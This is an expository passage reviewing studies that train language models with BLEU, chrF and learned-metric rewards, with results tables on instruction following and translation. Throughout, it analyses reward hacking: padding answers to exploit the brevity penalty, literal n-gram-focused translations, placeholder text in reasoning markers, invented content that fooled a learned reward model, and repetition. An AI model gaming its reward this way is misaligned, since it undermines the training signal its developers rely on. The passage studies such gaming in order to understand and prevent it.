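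*Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the advantages are all zero when every answer in a group succeeds or every answer fails. This can easily happen when answers are scored only as right or wrong. BLEU scores rarely tie, so almost every group provides a training signal, although the differences in score may be trivial.

Chang and colleagues drew their training data from a pool of 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, with reference answers of at most 512 tokens. People wrote about 45% of these references, and language models generated the rest. Before training, the researchers had the model answer the prompts and kept the 5,000 with the lowest BLEU scores. They then trained it on each of these prompts once, with eight answers of up to 512 tokens per prompt, for a total of 1,250 updates.

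The gains depended heavily on using hard prompts. In smaller runs with 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score rose from 34.3 before training to 45.3 with the hardest prompts and 38.8 with medium ones, but fell to 33.4 with the easiest.

One printed example suggests why training on hard prompts works. When asked for headlines about renewable bio-energy, the untrained model wrote about counting fruit in two baskets. BLEU can distinguish this from a relevant answer, even if it is bad at ranking two relevant answers.

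### Results on benchmarks

Chang and colleagues trained three models and tested them on four sets of instructions, with another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the judge. The table shows average scores out of 100. Llama started from a version that already had some supervised training on reference answers, because the original could not follow instructions well enough.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
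| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | Not tested |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, 1,250 updates | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own chatbot version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

The random reward was a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the answer. Training with it barely changed the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the gains from BLEU came from the information its scores carried about the answers. The translation experiments with a constant reward had left this in doubt for systems with little left to learn.

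The comparison with supervised training is less favorable to BLEU. After a single pass through the prompts, supervised training was clearly worse than the BLEU reward on both Qwen models. With as many updates as the BLEU run, supervised training was better on both Qwen models and about equal on Llama. Chang and colleagues note that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair. Still, the models seem able to learn much of what they learned from BLEU by imitating the same references directly.

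BLEU did better on a separate check of factual claims. On three sets of questions, the BLEU-trained 7B model scored 60.5, 89.0 and 54.2 for factual accuracy, compared with 60.7, 87.0 and 50.5 for the model trained with a reward model. It still made confident mistakes. When asked about the world's oldest living person, the models trained with BLEU, with a reward model and with supervision gave three different birth dates for Kane Tanaka, and all three failed the check. A wrong date lowers the BLEU score of a long answer only slightly.

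### Repetition and length

None of the BLEU-trained models collapsed into repeated phrases or very short answers. Chang and colleagues measured repetition as the share of an answer's one- to four-word phrases that repeat earlier ones, averaged over the four phrase lengths. The table gives this share and, in brackets, the average answer length in tokens.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
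| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised, one pass | 20.1% (947) | 22.6% (1,260) | 17.4% (675) |
| BLEU reward | 15.5% (686) | 19.5% (922) | 18.9% (578) |
| Reward model | 13.2% (554) | 15.9% (701) | 16.0% (764) |

Reward models have no explicit cap on repeats, yet training with one produced less repetition than training with BLEU in all three cases. Length may explain the difference for the Qwen models, since longer texts tend to reuse more words, but it can't explain the Llama results, where the BLEU-trained model wrote the shortest answers and repeated itself most. This was true on each of the four benchmarks. The differences are small, and there are no figures for the starting models, so it is unclear whether training with BLEU increased repetition or reduced it less than training with a reward model did. As with the stories, many references were long enough to make BLEU's cap on common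 words loose.

The BLEU-trained Qwen models began 27% (7B) and 52% (3B) of their answers with "Certainly!", which occurs in fewer than 1% of the references. The models trained with a reward model tended to use "Sure!" instead. Chang and colleagues doubt that the BLEU-trained models were reward hacking, because "Certainly!" rarely matches anything in the references. They suspect that GRPO amplified a slight tendency from the models' earlier training. BLEU barely penalized the habit, since two unmatched tokens lower the precision of a 300-word answer by less than 1%.

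### What human readers thought

Two people compared 120 pairs of answers, each with one answer from the 7B model trained with BLEU and one from the 7B model trained with the reward model. They did not know which model wrote which answer, and the researchers had removed openers such as "Certainly!" that would have identified the models. One person judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%.

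These percentages count ties in BLEU's favour, so the second reader preferred the reward model's answer outright in 47.5% of pairs. Agreement between the readers was also low. In the 63 pairs where both had a clear preference, it was 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both readers were co-authors of the paper, but they had not set up the task or seen any answers beforehand.

The comparison makes it unlikely that BLEU training ruined the text in a way the benchmarks missed, but it is too small to show that the two methods are equally good. The readers also did not compare the trained model with its starting point, so the evidence of improvement comes from the language-model judge.

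### When the references are too long

The most revealing failure came when Chang and colleagues trained the 7B model on the 1,000 hardest prompts, using answers from different sources as references.

| Source of references | Average length in tokens | Score after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original dataset | At most 512 each | 45.3 |
| o4-mini | 400 | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 300 | 42.4 |
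| Llama-3.1-8B | Not reported | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 670 | 34.6 |
| All of these except Llama | | 44.2 |
| No references (reward model) | | 44.1 |

Training with Gemini's references did little to improve the model's average score. Its score fell from 63.5 to 60.3 on one benchmark and from 16.2 to 10.1 on another, but rose by ten points on a third. Poor writing is unlikely to explain this, because Gemini ranked first on Chatbot Arena at the time and references from the much weaker Llama model worked well.

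Length is a more plausible cause, though this is an inference, since no experiment isolated its effect. The average Gemini reference was 670 tokens long, but the model could write at most 512 tokens in training. Against a reference of that length, even a 512-token answer would have a brevity penalty of exp(1 − 670/512), or about 0.73, and a 300-token answer would have a penalty of about 0.29.

Gemini's long references give the model a strong incentive to pad its answers. Suppose the model writes a complete answer of 300 tokens and then adds 212 tokens that match nothing in the reference. The n-gram precisions fall by about 41%, but the brevity penalty's multiplier becomes 2.5 times as large, so the BLEU score rises by about 47%. Against a 300-token reference, the same padding would lower the score by 41%. The model could therefore get a higher reward by running into the length limit in mid-sentence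 than by finishing its answer.

The run with several references fits this explanation. Its references included Gemini's answers but also shorter ones, which would have set the length for the brevity penalty, and the model did well. Chang and colleagues did not report the length of the Gemini-trained model's answers, which would help test the explanation. Gemini's style may also have been harder to imitate.

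BLEU's agreement with users was a poor predictor of this failure. BLEU agreed with users in 69.5% of cases when Gemini's answers were the only references, and in about 72% when Claude's were. Across the five language models that supplied references, the correlation between this agreement and the score after training was 0.34. Chang and colleagues call this "moderately strong", but with only five data points it could easily be chance.

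### Why there was so little gaming

At least four things could explain why the main runs produced sensible text: BLEU's guards, a fluent starting model, suitable references and short training. No published run seems to have trained a large language model on BLEU with one guard removed, so nobody has directly measured how much the guards contributed.

The closest comparison is a run with BERTScore as the reward, which has no cap on repeats because several copies of a word can match the same reference word. With five references, the BERTScore-trained model scored 44.2, the same as the BLEU-trained one. This suggests the model didn't need a cap to do well on the benchmarks, but Chang and colleagues reported no repetition figures for this run.

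Short training probably mattered more. The model saw each prompt only once, so it had no chance to memorise a reference and learn to write scrambled pieces of it. It would only learn an exploit that worked on thousands of different prompts. Padding is one of the few that could, but the references in the main runs were too short for padding to raise the score.

Longer training also may not have kept helping. When the training set grew from the 1,000 hardest prompts to 5,000, the score rose from 44.1 to 45.9 with the reward model but fell from 45.3 to 44.6 with BLEU. These are small differences between single runs, and the added prompts were easier, where BLEU seems to be less useful. Chang and colleagues did not report how much BLEU itself rose in any run, so it is hard to tell how strongly the models were optimised for it.

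The brevity penalty clearly affects the reward, and whether it helps or hurts depends on the references. The case that clipping matters is as weak as it was for the earlier translation systems, because a fluent model seldom repeats an n-gram often enough to reach the cap.

### Translation with BLEU alone

Translation is easier for BLEU to score than open-ended writing, because good translations of the same sentence share more words. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train language models that write out their reasoning before they translate. They compared three rewards: BLEU; COMETKiwi, a neural metric that scores a translation against its source without a reference; and the sum of the two. XCOMET, another neural metric, was not used in training. The table shows the results for a 7B model.

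| Reward | Chinese to English: BLEU, COMETKiwi, XCOMET | English to Chinese: BLEU, COMETKiwi, XCOMET |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 18.23, 68.27, 84.99 | 31.14, 63.38, 69.83 |
| BLEU | 23.56, 65.35, 82.12 | 40.11, 64.57, 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi | 16.62, 71.66, 86.07 | 23.07, 72.07, 79.37 |
| Both | 23.98, 70.81, 86.17 | 40.97, 69.43, 76.36 |

For Chinese-to-English translation, training on BLEU raised the BLEU score by more than five points, while both neural metrics fell below their starting values. This looks like a mild form of gaming, in which the model learns the references' wording at the expense of meaning. Feng and colleagues describe the resulting translations as literal and focused on n-grams. For English-to-Chinese translation, BLEU rose by nine points and the neural metrics hardly changed.

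The combined reward produced higher BLEU scores than the BLEU reward did, in both directions and also for a smaller model. Similarly, translation systems trained on SIMILE scored higher on BLEU than those trained on BLEU. BLEU alone may therefore be a poor reward even for raising BLEU scores.

No humans rated these translations, and the neural metrics may share errors. Feng and colleagues plotted the length of the whole response, including the reasoning, but gave no length ratios for the translations. They turned off the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that penalty can't explain why the BLEU-trained models kept producing usable translations.

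Besides scoring the translation, the reward required the model to put its reasoning between two markers. Some Llama and Tower models filled the space with placeholder text. This was the clearest gaming in the study, and it was unrelated to translation quality.

### BLEU as a guard for other rewards

More recent translation work often uses BLEU to keep a model from exploiting a learned reward. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, first trained a reward model to tell GPT-4o's translations of video subtitles from those of a weaker model. It was right 99.5% of the time. When they trained the weaker model on this reward, the reward kept rising, but the model began to add content that was not in the source. The translations stayed at a normal length, so a length penalty could not have detected this. BLEU would at least have given no credit for invented words that matched nothing in the reference.

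Li and colleagues then retrained the reward model on the translator's latest output after each round. In one version, the reward model also had to predict the translation's BLEU score. For English to Chinese, the starting model scored 31.50 on BLEU and 65.41 on COMETKiwi.

| Round | Without BLEU: BLEU, COMETKiwi | With predicted BLEU: BLEU, COMETKiwi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33.34, 69.64 | 34.76, 69.12 |
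| 2 | 31.74, 70.83 | 38.62, 69.72 |
| 3 | 30.14, 71.91 | 39.39, 72.60 |

Without the BLEU part, BLEU fell from round to round while COMETKiwi rose. With it, both scores rose, and by the third round both were higher than without it. Even with the BLEU part, both scores ended below those of the starting model on translation between English and German, which was not part of the training.

BLEU's guards affected the reward only indirectly, because the reward model predicted BLEU from the source and the translation without seeing a reference. It did not clip n-gram counts or apply the brevity penalty itself. Its average error was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, it predicted 0.29 for a translation whose actual BLEU score was 0.11.

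*Translation with Thought* (2026) used real BLEU scores for the same purpose. When the researchers trained a model only on COMET metrics, its BLEU score dropped rapidly, and the model started to write vague paraphrases and copy words from the source. The researchers therefore added BLEU to the reward. The drop in BLEU alone would not have proved gaming, because good paraphrases also lower the score.

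Gehrmann credits meaning-based metrics with greatly reducing the reward hacking that overlap scores had caused. In these later studies the roles are partly reversed, and an overlap score limits the exploitation of learned metrics. The two kinds of score have different weaknesses, so a text that exploits one often does badly on the other.

### Rewards based on characters

Other researchers have turned to chrF, which compares runs of characters instead of words. A word with the wrong ending still gets partial credit, which helps when the model is learning a language it barely knows. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) uses chrF as the only measure of quality and gives a reward of zero if the response contains no readable translation. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) does much the same for legal texts but adds a reward for following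 the format. Its training was unstable until the researchers lowered the learning rate.

chrF caps repeated matches as BLEU does, but it has no brevity penalty. It combines precision with recall and, in its usual form, weights recall more heavily:

chrF = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Short output loses recall, so leaving text out doesn't help the score. Padding is a bigger risk. If we treat all runs of characters alike, adding text to a translation with a chrF of 0.5 raises the expected score when the added runs have more than a 10% chance of matching. If the score were precision alone and the translation were as long as its reference, the threshold would be 50%.

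*TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a system whose rewards are chrF, two learned measures of translation errors, and a learned measure of naturalness. Only chrF uses a reference, and language models wrote the references.

### Repetition when a model is the judge

When a task has no reference texts, a language model can grade the output. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a small model to write stories that a judge model scored against a fixed checklist. The reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the stories' win rate against the original model's stories did not improve steadily. A score for repeated n-grams rose from 11.51 to 13.58, and some stories contained stray non-English tokens. Motwani and colleagues link the repetition to judges that overlook redundant wording. Clipped counts would at least stop rewarding that repetition.

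However, their remedy was to have the judge compare stories in pairs on one criterion at a time, rather than to count words. They added a new criterion every 100 updates, before the model could learn to exploit the earlier ones. The repetition score fell to 7.52, well below where it had started, and professional annotators preferred the new stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons.
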